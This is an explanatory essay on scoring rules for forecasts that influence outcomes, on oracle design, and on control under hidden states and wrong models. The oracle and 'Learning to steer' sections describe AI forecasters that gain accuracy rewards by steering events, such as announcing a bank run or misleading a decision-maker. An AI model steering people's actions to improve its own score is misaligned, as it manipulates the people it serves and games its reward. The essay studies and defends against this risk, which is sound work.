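Some rewards for accuracy encourage dishonest forecasts, even when the forecasts can't affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 30%. The outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster is fined the difference between forecast and outcome. The average fine is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for announcing 30%, but only 0.30 for announcing 0%. If the fine is instead the square of the difference, the average is 0.21 for announcing 30% and still 0.30 for announcing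 0%. As in the exam example, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)² for a forecast p and a true probability q. Since the forecaster can't change q here, the expected fine is lowest when p = q.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. All such rules share a structure. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q. The expected score for announcing p is then the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve G at p:

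S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

For a strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere. A tangent to G therefore lies below it except at the point where they touch, so no forecast has a higher expected score than p = q.

This argument holds q fixed while p varies. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy, who studied these rules in 1956, stated the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Without this assumption, the curvature of G is a problem for the client. A strictly convex curve can't be flat, so an honest forecaster expects a better score in some situations than in others, and gains by bringing about the higher-scoring ones.

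### A forecaster that prefers the bank run

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of a run if a newspaper puts the chance at 60% or less, and a 98% chance if the newspaper announces anything higher. Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that announcing them makes them correct: 30% and 98%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the second. A forecaster that maximises accuracy therefore announces 98%, which makes a run much more likely, even though its forecasts are honest and well calibrated.

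The logarithmic score also favours the run, but some strictly proper rules do not. For example, the client could add a fixed fine k whenever a run occurs. In the ordinary theory, the fine does not affect honesty because the forecaster can't influence whether a run occurs. Here, it adds 0.98k to the expected penalty for announcing 98% but only 0.30k to the expected penalty for announcing 30%, so the forecaster prefers to announce 30% if k is above 0.28. However, the client has to decide which outcome it wants and know roughly how strongly depositors react.

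Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example with a smooth reaction function and three self-consistent forecasts. Their formula gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | True chance once announced | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
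| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

No strictly proper scoring rule makes 60% the best of the self-consistent forecasts, because a strictly convex curve is always higher at one or both ends of an interval than at any given point inside it. The forecaster's best choice overall is 100%, which isn't self-consistent.

### How far the best forecast strays from the truth

A small exaggeration lowers the agent's expected loss because the added penalty for being wrong is tiny at first. In the exam example, raising the self-consistent prediction of about 77% by one percentage point adds about 0.00006 to the expected loss for being wrong, but it also makes the results more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by about 0.0013.

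Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no choice of rule rules this out. For any strictly proper rule, and any probability p\* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function under which p\* is the only self-consistent forecast and yet another forecast scores better. The proof uses outcomes that almost copy the forecast:

R(p) = (1 − α)p + αp\*.

If α were 0, every forecast would come true, and some would score better than p\* because G is not flat. A very small α hardly changes the expected scores, so one of these forecasts still beats p\* even though it no longer quite comes true. More generally, for smooth reactions drawn at random from a broad class, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent if it lies strictly between 0 and 1. With squared error, such a forecast can be self-consistent only if it is exactly 50% or if the reaction function is flat at that point, as in the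 newspaper example.

How far the best forecast strays depends on the strength of the forecaster's influence. Let L be the steepest slope of the reaction function. With squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best forecast and the true probability is at most L times the forecast's distance from 50%. If L is below 1, dividing this by 1 − L gives a limit on the distance to the self-consistent forecast. The exam example, with a slope of 0.25 and a best prediction of 90%, reaches both limits exactly: 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, and 10/0.75 ≈ 13 points. For linear reactions that move with the forecast, the worst cases are:

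| Slope of the reaction | Largest gap between forecast and true probability | Largest distance from the self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 0.25 | 12.5 points | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 10 points | 50 points |

The last row is the most worrying, because a client who checks accuracy would see a smaller error than at a slope of 0.5, with just as much steering. When the self-consistent forecast is 50% and the slope is 0.8, the forecaster announces 100% (or 0%) and is only 10 points off, because the outcome moves most of the way toward the forecast.

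Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the forecast. The average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.10, on a scale where certainty about one outcome is 1.41 away from certainty about another. Errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

A specially designed rule can make the error as small as the client likes if there are only two outcomes and the client knows a limit on L. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule in which the slope of G grows exponentially with p, but this makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error below one point when L is 0.5, the rule has to penalize a small mistake at 70% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same mistake at 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.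 The exponential rule also still gives the best score to the highest self-consistent forecast, so it would reward the newspaper most for announcing the bank run. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a more specific model of influence, which also allows for audits. Strictly proper rules still reward manipulation in that model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't.

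### Forecasts that guide a choice

With conditional forecasts, the result of each option no longer depends on the forecast, but the forecast still affects which option someone takes. Suppose a company can launch a product under plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 25% chance. It asks a forecaster about both and picks the plan with the higher forecast.

If the forecaster is honest, the company picks plan A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives plan A a 20% chance and is honest about plan B, the company picks B, and the expected error falls to 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. Because the company never tries plan A, only the accurate forecast for plan B is scored.

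In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the client always takes the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues extend the problem to clients who choose in other ways. A client might pick the less predictable option whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, which would put an honest forecaster at a disadvantage. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct forecasts for every way the forecasts could influence the choice.

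One solution is for the client to choose at random. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a forecaster maximizes its expected score by being honest if every option has some chance of being taken and the client divides each score by that chance. If the company has a 1% chance of picking plan A, the score for that plan's forecast is multiplied by 100 when the plan is picked, so the forecaster can't make the forecast matter less by talking the company out of the plan. However, the company must be willing to take even terrible options occasionally, and Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that a human decision-maker often can't commit to this.

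### Paying for results, or only for avoidable error

Boeken and colleagues propose two repairs. One, for a client who picks the option with the highest expected utility, is to pay the forecaster the client's utility plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error). On average, the forecaster earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by being honest and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41 by lying about plan A. The utility payment makes the forecaster want the company to choose plan A, but the company would do so at any forecast for A above 25%, and the bonus makes 50% the best of these forecasts.

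The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options, since otherwise predictability could again outweigh results. The client therefore needs to know how small that difference could be, and if two options may be almost equally good, the bonus has to be almost zero. The forecaster still has no reason to be accurate about options the client doesn't take. More fundamentally, the client must be able to state its utility correctly, because a forecaster that maximises a badly stated utility will steer towards the wrong results.

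The other repair doesn't require a utility. It charges the forecaster only for the avoidable part of the squared error, (p − q)², and not for q(1 − q), which is due to chance. The client doesn't know q but can estimate the avoidable part if several outcomes follow from the same forecast. If the newspaper issues the same forecast p for n similar banks and a share s of them suffer runs, the charge is

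(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for the fact that s differs from q by chance. Suppose each of two banks has a 30% chance of a run, and the forecast is also 30%. The charge is 0.09 if neither bank has a run (49% probability), −0.21 if one does (42%), and 0.49 if both do (9%), so the average charge is exactly zero.

A forecast of 98% would also have an average charge of zero, so the newspaper no longer gains by causing runs, but it doesn't gain by preventing them either. The method also needs at least two independent outcomes for each option the client takes, which excludes one-off events such as a war or a merger.

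### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to pay forecasters for being more accurate than each other. Suppose the company asks two forecasters about its plans, pays each the other's squared error minus their own, and believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. If both falsely give plan A a 20% chance, the company picks plan B, their errors are equal, and neither earns anything. Either could do better by announcing the true 50%. The company would then pick plan A, and the honest forecaster would earn 0.09 on average, because their expected error would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34.

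Overstating a plan's chances also fails. If one forecaster gives plan B a 60% chance, the company picks B, and a rival who announces the true chance of 25% earns about 0.12. Steering the company towards a plan that is easy to predict lowers both forecasters' errors equally, so their payments don't change. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the best plan and all forecasters are honest about it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules, where one forecaster's gain is always the others' loss, achieve this.

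The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It also requires options specific enough that a forecaster cannot influence choices left open within them. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch, so a forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders. It might predict an unenjoyable meal so that the professor picks something cheap. Listing every dish would make the set of options very large, but Hudson shows that repeatedly comparing one half of the options with the other finds the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons.

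Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Networks that could raise their score by influencing the choice became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained against a copy of themselves improved on all three measures. The method still worked when dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gave some of the competing copies slightly different forecasts.

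### An answer that leaves nothing to choose

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) doesn't try to remove an oracle's influence, because people consult oracles so that the answers will affect what they do. The danger is instead that several answers may be self-consistent, which leaves the oracle free to pick the one it prefers.

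Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that would result if people settled on any subset of it and acted on that, including the empty subset, which stands for hearing no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set. To find it, one starts with the probability that would result if the oracle said nothing, adds the one that would result if it announced that figure, then adds the reactions to every combination of figures found so far, and continues until nothing new appears or the set approaches a limit. Enlarging the set can add reactions but never remove any, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the process has a smallest fixed point. Unlike the 1954 argument, this doesn't require the reaction to be continuous.

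If the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper is silent, the answer is 30%. If depositors are already nervous and silence leads to a 70% chance, announcing 70% raises it to 98%, and the answer contains both figures. Even the epidemic example has an answer. Silence leads to many infections, announcing 100% leads to few, and announcing 0% leads to many again, so the smallest set is {0%, 100%}. This set is correct but doesn't help the officials decide.

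The result depends heavily on what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. In Heitzig's example, the oracle forecasts whether a start-up will succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. Silence leads to a 40% chance of success, and the process drifts down from there, so the answer includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. The answer is also awkward to report because it covers the range from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast gives 10% to 90%. Someone has to choose between the two versions, but they can do so before anyone asks a question. The oracle also needs to estimate how people would react to every set it might report, but it observes their reaction only to the set it does report.

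*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has a separate part of the system choose among self-consistent forecasts, using explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion Heitzig suggests is to choose the smallest set.

### Learning to steer

All of these results concern a forecaster that picks the forecast with the best expected score. A learning system may never become such a forecaster, even if steering would improve its score.

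According to one argument, rewarding accuracy would give an agent a reason to steer events. A very capable model might learn to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory where the staff read its predictions. To be accurate, it has to find predictions that remain true once people have read them. If there are several, the argument goes, training will favour models that pick the one with the best score. For example, if two colleagues, Alice and Bob, distrust each other, a prediction that Alice will denounce Bob could start a feud, and a prediction that she will support him could reconcile them. The model would make the prediction that leads to the more predictable outcome.

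The argument's author later withdrew it. Suppose the model predicts a feud 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time, and each prediction makes itself true. The data will then contain 70% feuds and 30% reconciliations, which matches what the model already produces. Even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail, training to match the data doesn't push the model to produce more of them. The author still expected simpler self-consistent predictions to become somewhat more common because they are easier to learn, but this is different from searching for the predictions that score best.

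The calculus of training shows the same thing. Many models learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments in the direction that would have reduced the error on the latest data. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the slope of the squared error is 2(p − y) if we treat y as given, and its average is 2(p − R(p)). This is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. The slope of the expected error with the reaction included has an extra term:

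2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term is the incentive to steer, and ordinary training leaves it out. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that learns this way and starts with a forecast of 50% will move to 30% and stay there, although a forecast of 98% would have a tenth of the error. If it starts at 70%, it will end at 98%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning rules that take outcomes as given, including repeated retraining, lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, but do not push towards the one whose outcome is most predictable.

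Other kinds of training bring the incentive back. A newspaper that tries many forecasts and records the average score of each will find that 98% does best. Oesterheld and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can work this way. Selecting among whole models can too. If a company trains twenty forecasters from different starting points and keeps the one with the smallest error after deployment, it will keep one that announces bank runs, even though no forecaster learned to prefer bank runs. For this reason, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns against selecting versions of a model by their error after deployment. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it were absent, and point out that a change in the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it.

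Training a model on old records doesn't rule out steering either. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein note that such records contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. A model that ignores its influence and a model that exploits it would fit the records equally well, so the records can't determine how the model will behave once people read its forecasts. A model that has learned to search for high-scoring answers might take its own influence into account in that search.

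Developers could instead hide a random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known and train only on those cases, an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. The newspaper would then learn to predict the chance of a run when nobody reads its forecast. This wastes most of the data, and Heitzig objects that anyone who does read the forecast gets a prediction about a world in which nobody read it. Hudson and Treutlein add that hiding one forecast achieves little if people can get the same information elsewhere. If two companies each train an oracle this way and publish its forecasts, each oracle will take account of the other's published forecast, and the two can still arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction.

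## How much does an agent lose when it cannot see the whole state?

An agent may know exactly how the world reacts to its actions and still not know what state the world is in. A driver in winter can't see how slippery the road is, and a doctor can't look at an infection directly. Sometimes the agent can learn the state just by waiting for more observations, sometimes it has to act to find out, and sometimes it can't find out at all.

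### A train with only a speedometer

Suppose a train is in a tunnel, and its state consists of its position p and its speed v. Each second the train moves forward by v, and the driver changes the speed by u:

next p = p + v

next v = v + u

If the only sensor measures position, the driver can work out the speed by subtracting one reading from the next, but if it measures only speed, the driver can't work out the position. Position has no effect on speed, so a train that entered the tunnel 10 metres further along would produce the same readings forever.

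A system is observable if the readings, together with the agent's own actions, are enough to work out the whole state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept. In a linear system, each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values and the actions. Such a system with two variables is observable if two successive readings give two independent equations for them. The position sensor gives p and then p + v, which is enough to solve for both variables. The speed sensor gives v and then v + u, and since the driver knows u, the second reading adds nothing.

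Sensor noise is a milder problem. If each position reading has an independent error with variance 1, the average of 100 readings from a stationary train has an error variance of only 0.01. But a driver who has only speed readings can't work out where the train started, however many readings there are. If the starting position has a variance of 100 square metres (a typical error of 10 metres), the expected squared error when stopping at a platform is at least 100 square metres unless the driver has another source of information, such as a marker on the tunnel wall. A hidden variable does no harm if the goal doesn't depend on it, so a driver who only has to obey a speed limit loses nothing by not knowing the train's position.

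### When estimating and acting can be separated

In a classical case from control theory, an agent can deal with hidden states very simply. The system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve), the cost is quadratic, and the agent's actions don't affect how much it can learn from its sensors.

For a single round, suppose the agent's estimate of x is m, with variance P. It can add u to x at a cost of u², and it then pays the square of the result. The expected cost is

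(m + u)² + P + u².

The term P is the extra loss from not seeing x, and no choice of u changes it. The other terms are the loss the agent would have if x were exactly equal to its estimate m. The best action is therefore the one it would take in that case, u = −m/2. Acting as if the estimate were exact is called certainty-equivalent control.

Here, the agent's actions don't affect how accurate its later estimates are, even over many rounds. If the sensor measures x with added noise of variance 1, a reading lowers the variance of the agent's estimation error from P to P/(1 + P) regardless of its earlier actions, because the agent can subtract their known effect. Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately and connect them afterwards, which is known as the separation principle.

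Watching the system is also worthwhile in this case. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares certainty-equivalent control with a fixed plan, which lists all the actions in advance and ignores the readings. It proves that, if the agent has the right model of the system, the advantage of certainty-equivalent control grows in proportion to the number of rounds, except in degenerate cases.

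### Paying to find out

The separation fails when actions affect what the agent sees. Suppose a farmer can treat a field with lime, which makes the soil less acidic, or sulphur, which makes it more acidic. Let u be the amount of treatment, positive for lime and negative for sulphur. Let x be the harvest gained per unit of lime, which is negative if the soil is already too alkaline. The farmer's estimate of x is 0, with variance 1. Each season the harvest changes by ux plus a weather effect with variance 1. The treatment costs u²/2 and wears off by the next season.

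If the farmer's estimate is m, the expected profit is mu − u²/2, which is highest at u = m. A certainty-equivalent farmer whose estimate is 0 therefore applies no lime. The harvest then reflects only the weather, so the estimate stays at 0. The farmer can go on applying no lime forever, even if the field badly needs it.

After a treatment of size u, the remaining variance of x is 1/(1 + u²), so a farmer who tries one unit of lime halves it. An action taken for what it reveals is called a probe. This one loses 0.5 on average, because the lime is as likely to hurt the harvest as to help it.

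The benefit comes in later seasons, when the farmer can act on an estimate that is no longer 0. Acting on an estimate of m earns m²/2 on average. Because the estimate was 0 before the probe, the average of m² afterwards equals the amount by which the probe lowers the variance, which is 0.5. The farmer can therefore expect to earn 0.25 per season, so the probe repays its cost after two more seasons.

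If there are N later seasons, a probe of size u changes the farmer's total expected profit by

(N/2) × u²/(1 + u²) − u²/2.

This is positive if u² is below N − 1, and it is highest when u² = √N − 1.

| Later seasons | Best probe | Expected cost | Expected later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.5 | 45 |

With more than one later season, these figures understate the gain, because the later treatments also reveal something about the soil.

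Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the name dual control for problems of this kind. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Feldbaum saw that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer it towards the goal and disturb it to learn how to steer it better later. The driver on the winter road does the second by tapping the brakes before the first bend.

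*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a cautious controller that looks only one step ahead and acts less strongly when it is uncertain what its actions will do. This avoids some immediate losses, but unlike a dual controller, it never explores. On the farm, smaller treatments would also reveal less about the soil.

A probe is worthless if the agent has no use for the information. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study the same kind of sensor as the farmer's and ask when the certainty-equivalent action is still the best one in a given round. Since any fall in the variance P increases the average of m² by the same amount, the average of m² + P doesn't change. If the agent's later costs equal m² + P, which is the expected value of x², learning more about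 x won't lower them. A farmer who owed a fee of x² and could do nothing about it would be in this position. In general, the later cost J must satisfy the equation that describes how heat spreads along a rod:

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, in linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty-equivalent control is optimal only if the agent's actions don't affect the accuracy of its estimates. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof and gave a counterexample. An agent whose actions affect what it sees should therefore check whether better information would change its later results before it acts to get that information.

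### When certainty-equivalent control stops learning

The farmer's soil stays the same from year to year, but most hidden states change, so old information goes out of date. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study this case in a system with a single state variable:

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

reading = Cux + noise

The cost per round is quadratic in x and u. A lies between −1 and 1, so the state tends back towards zero even without any action. In the main simulation, A is 0.8, B and C are 1, the cost is x² + u², and the first noise term has variance 1. Without any action, the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8.

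In this system, the certainty-equivalent action is about −0.46 times the estimate once the end is far off. When the estimate is close to zero, the agent barely acts, so the reading is almost all noise. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues measure how much the agent learns from its own certainty-equivalent actions with an information-strength parameter,

q = A²K²C²Σ²/σ²,

where K is the factor of −0.46, Σ is the variance of 2.8, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. Here q is about 1.06/σ², so a noisier sensor means a lower q.

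When the estimate is near zero, each round multiplies the average squared estimate by about D² + q, where D = A + BK is the share of the state that remains after the agent's correction. Here D² is about 0.11, so if q is 0.5, the factor is 0.61, and after ten rounds the average squared estimate is less than a hundredth of its original size. As the estimate shrinks, the agent acts less and so learns less. Its total advantage over a fixed plan stays below some limit however long it runs. If its first estimate is exactly zero, the agent, like the farmer, never learns anything and does no better than the fixed plan.

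Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on four thresholds for q. For the simulated system, their formulas give:

| Information strength q | Noise variance σ² | Advantage of the optimal policy over a fixed plan | Advantage of certainty-equivalent control over a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Above 13.7 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.08 to 0.22 | 4.8 to 13.7 | Not settled | Bounded |
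| 0.22 to 0.89 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Grows with the number of rounds | Bounded |
| 0.89 to 3.45 | 0.3 to 1.2 | Grows with the number of rounds | Not settled |
| Above 3.45 | Below 0.3 | Grows with the number of rounds | Grows with the number of rounds |

In the top row, the sensor is so poor that no policy gains much by watching it. In the bottom row, an agent that only tries to control the state learns enough along the way. Certainty-equivalent control does badly only in the middle row, because the agent doesn't collect the useful information available there. The gap between certainty-equivalent and optimal control then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

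The optimal policy is hard to compute, so the proof for the middle row uses a simpler one that takes the certainty-equivalent action in most rounds. The policy probes by adding a small fixed amount to this action when the estimate is near zero, the uncertainty is near its maximum, and it hasn't probed recently. A probe can move the estimate away from zero, and the certainty-equivalent actions that follow are then large enough to be informative without a probe.

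In 2,000 simulated runs of each policy with q at 0.5, the advantage of certainty-equivalent control soon stopped growing, while the probing policy's advantage kept rising. The losses from probing exceeded the gains when the sensor was very noisy, and the two policies did about equally well when it was very good. A simulated system with three state variables showed the same pattern, although the thresholds apply only to systems with one.

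### A warning that hides its own effect

The farmer learns by acting, as does the driver by braking. But acting on a warning often makes it harder to learn whether the warning was right, because a successful response prevents the event that would have confirmed it.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with influenza. A health service finds that the risk is high and vaccinates widely. The risk then looks low in later records, and a naive reader would conclude that people no longer need the vaccine. The original model estimated the risk of illness without a warning, but a model fitted to the later records estimates P(illness \| do(warning)), the risk once people have received the warning and responded to it.

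Collecting more of the same records doesn't reveal how many people would fall ill without the vaccine. Suppose everyone at risk heeds the warning and gets vaccinated, and 2% of them fall ill. Perhaps 20% would have fallen ill without the vaccine, which means it prevents nine cases in ten. Or perhaps only 2% would have fallen ill anyway, and the vaccine does nothing. Both explanations fit equally well, however many years the records cover.

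As with the heart-attack drug, a useful model can therefore seem to be failing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The paper suggests recording how often doctors follow the model's advice. If they usually do, the model's apparent errors may mean that it is working.

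If the hospital retrains the model on these results, patients may get too little treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors give full treatment at a predicted risk of 50% and proportionally less below that. The first model predicts 50%, so the patient gets full treatment and the risk falls to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the patient gets a fifth of the treatment and the risk rises to 42%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at about 28%, which matches the patient's actual risk. The patient then gets only a little over half of the full treatment, and the risk is nearly three times the 10% possible with full treatment.

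Hospitals might try to learn the untreated risk from patients who had a high score but weren't treated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that this isn't enough. Doctors usually have a reason for not treating someone, such as the patient looking healthier than the score implies, so these patients don't represent the other high-scoring patients.

### What it costs to withhold a warning

A more reliable method is a holdout set, which resembles Armstrong's idea of hiding a random share of the forecasts. The hospital withholds the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, treats them as it would if the score didn't exist, and trains the next model on their outcomes.

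The group must be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of the score. If N is the total number of people and n of them are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to help decide who should take it. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, N is 400,000. Using simulated data, two methods of calculation gave best holdout set sizes of about 10,300 and 13,300 women. Both sizes led to almost the same number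 of cases, around 8,170 over five years, so the exact size matters little. On these figures, a few dozen women at most would develop the disorder because they had no score.

With a holdout set, the harm per person from not knowing the true risks falls as the population grows. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that risks drift over time and that the harm from a bad score is proportional to its mean squared error. If the holdout set and the frequency of updates suit the population, the total extra harm compared with knowing the true risks grows only as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. It grows in proportion to N if the hospital either never updates the model or retrains it on people who had scores. In a population 1,000 times as large, the total extra harm is then about 100 times as great with a holdout set, rather than 1,000 times.

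Companies can also randomise the response to a warning instead of the warning itself. An abstract from PyData, which runs data analysis conferences, describes how the payments company Stripe blocks transactions that look fraudulent and so never sees how they would have turned out. It proposes adding some randomness to the live system. Suppose a company would normally block 1,000 payments but lets a random 5% of them through. If 40 of those 50 prove fraudulent, the company can estimate that about 800 of the 1,000, or 80%, were fraudulent. It has to let 40 fraudulent payments through to learn this, and the estimated share could easily be off by 6 percentage points.

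How fast such costs add up depends on what the agent can observe and at what price. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a spam filter as an example. The filter loses 1 for each wrong guess and never finds out which guesses were wrong, but for a price c it can answer "don't know" and learn the truth about that message. Its regret is its total loss minus the loss from the best single answer in hindsight. After n messages, the worst-case regret of the best method grows as follows:

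| Price of an answer | Growth of regret | For a million messages, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 0 |
| Up to 0.5 | √n, up to logarithmic factors | 1,000 |
| Above 0.5 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Not for sale | n | 1,000,000 |

The change occurs at 0.5 because tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.5 per message. If the loss for "don't know" is higher than that, it is never the best answer in itself, and the filter uses it only to get information. In *apple tasting* problems, only one of two choices reveals the outcome, as when a company sees what happens to the payments it allows but not to those it blocks. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classifies these as problems where regret grows as √n.

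In medicine, withholding a score raises practical and ethical difficulties. Doctors who have used a score for years may judge patients in the holdout set by what they learned from it, so the set no longer shows what happens without a score. Randomly assigning whole hospitals to use the model or not can prevent this, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed.

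Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think holdout sets are easiest to justify where ordinary care already works well and mistakes aren't life-threatening, as with tooth decay. They conclude that where every patient must get a score, hospitals have to accept a less accurate score for everyone.

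## How much does an agent lose when its model is wrong?

An agent can see the whole state and still choose badly because it misjudges what its actions do. Its loss depends on the kind of mistake as well as the size, and mistakes about the agent's own influence can cause very large losses.

### A seller who moves the price

Suppose a fishing company decides each day how many crates to sell at a small market. The first crate would bring a profit of almost p, but every crate the company sells lowers the profit on all of them by k. Selling u crates therefore earns

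u(p − ku).

This is highest at u = p/(2k), where the company earns p²/(4k). But the company doesn't know k. It acts on an estimate k̂, so it sells p/(2k̂) crates. If we put this into the profit formula and divide by the highest possible profit, we get

2k/k̂ − (k/k̂)² = 1 − (1 − k/k̂)².

The share of profit lost is therefore (1 − k/k̂)². With p = $100 and k = $1, the results are:

| Believed impact per crate (k̂) | Crates sold | Profit per crate | Total profit | Share of profit lost |
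|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 125 | −$25 | −$3,125 | 225% |
| $0.50 | 100 | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| $0.90 | 55.6 | $44.4 | $2,469 | 1.2% |
| $1.00 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | 0% |
| $1.10 | 45.5 | $54.5 | $2,479 | 0.8% |
| $2.00 | 25 | $75 | $1,875 | 25% |

Small errors in a company's estimate of its effect on the price barely reduce its profit, but large underestimates do more harm than large overestimates. A company that believes its effect is twice the true size loses a quarter of its profit, while one that believes it is half the true size loses all of it. A company that overestimates its effect can never lose more than its whole profit, because at worst it sells nothing. Underestimating the effect can cause unlimited losses, and a company that thinks it has no effect on the price would sell as much as it could catch.

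A company that knows it is uncertain about k can earn more on average by considering the possible values than by picking one. Suppose k is equally likely to be $0.50 or $1.50. The profit formula is linear in k, so the company should use the average k, $1, and sell 50 crates, which earns $2,500 on average. If it instead averages the best quantities for the two cases, 100 and 33 crates, it sells 67 crates and earns only $2,222 on average.

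### Errors that build up over a long plan

The fishing company makes one choice and sees the result the same day. An agent that plans many steps ahead also has to predict where each step will leave it, and an early error makes all the later predictions less reliable. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 as part of a method for learning to act well in an unknown environment, bounds the effect of such errors. If an environment has a finite number of states and a model's rewards and transition probabilities are all close enough to the true ones, then every policy earns nearly the same reward in the model as in reality.

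Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state a simple version. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor below 1. In every state, the model may get the expected reward wrong by up to r and assign up to a share e of the probability to the wrong next states. The model's estimate of a policy's value is then wrong by at most

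r/(1 − γ) + γe/(1 − γ)².

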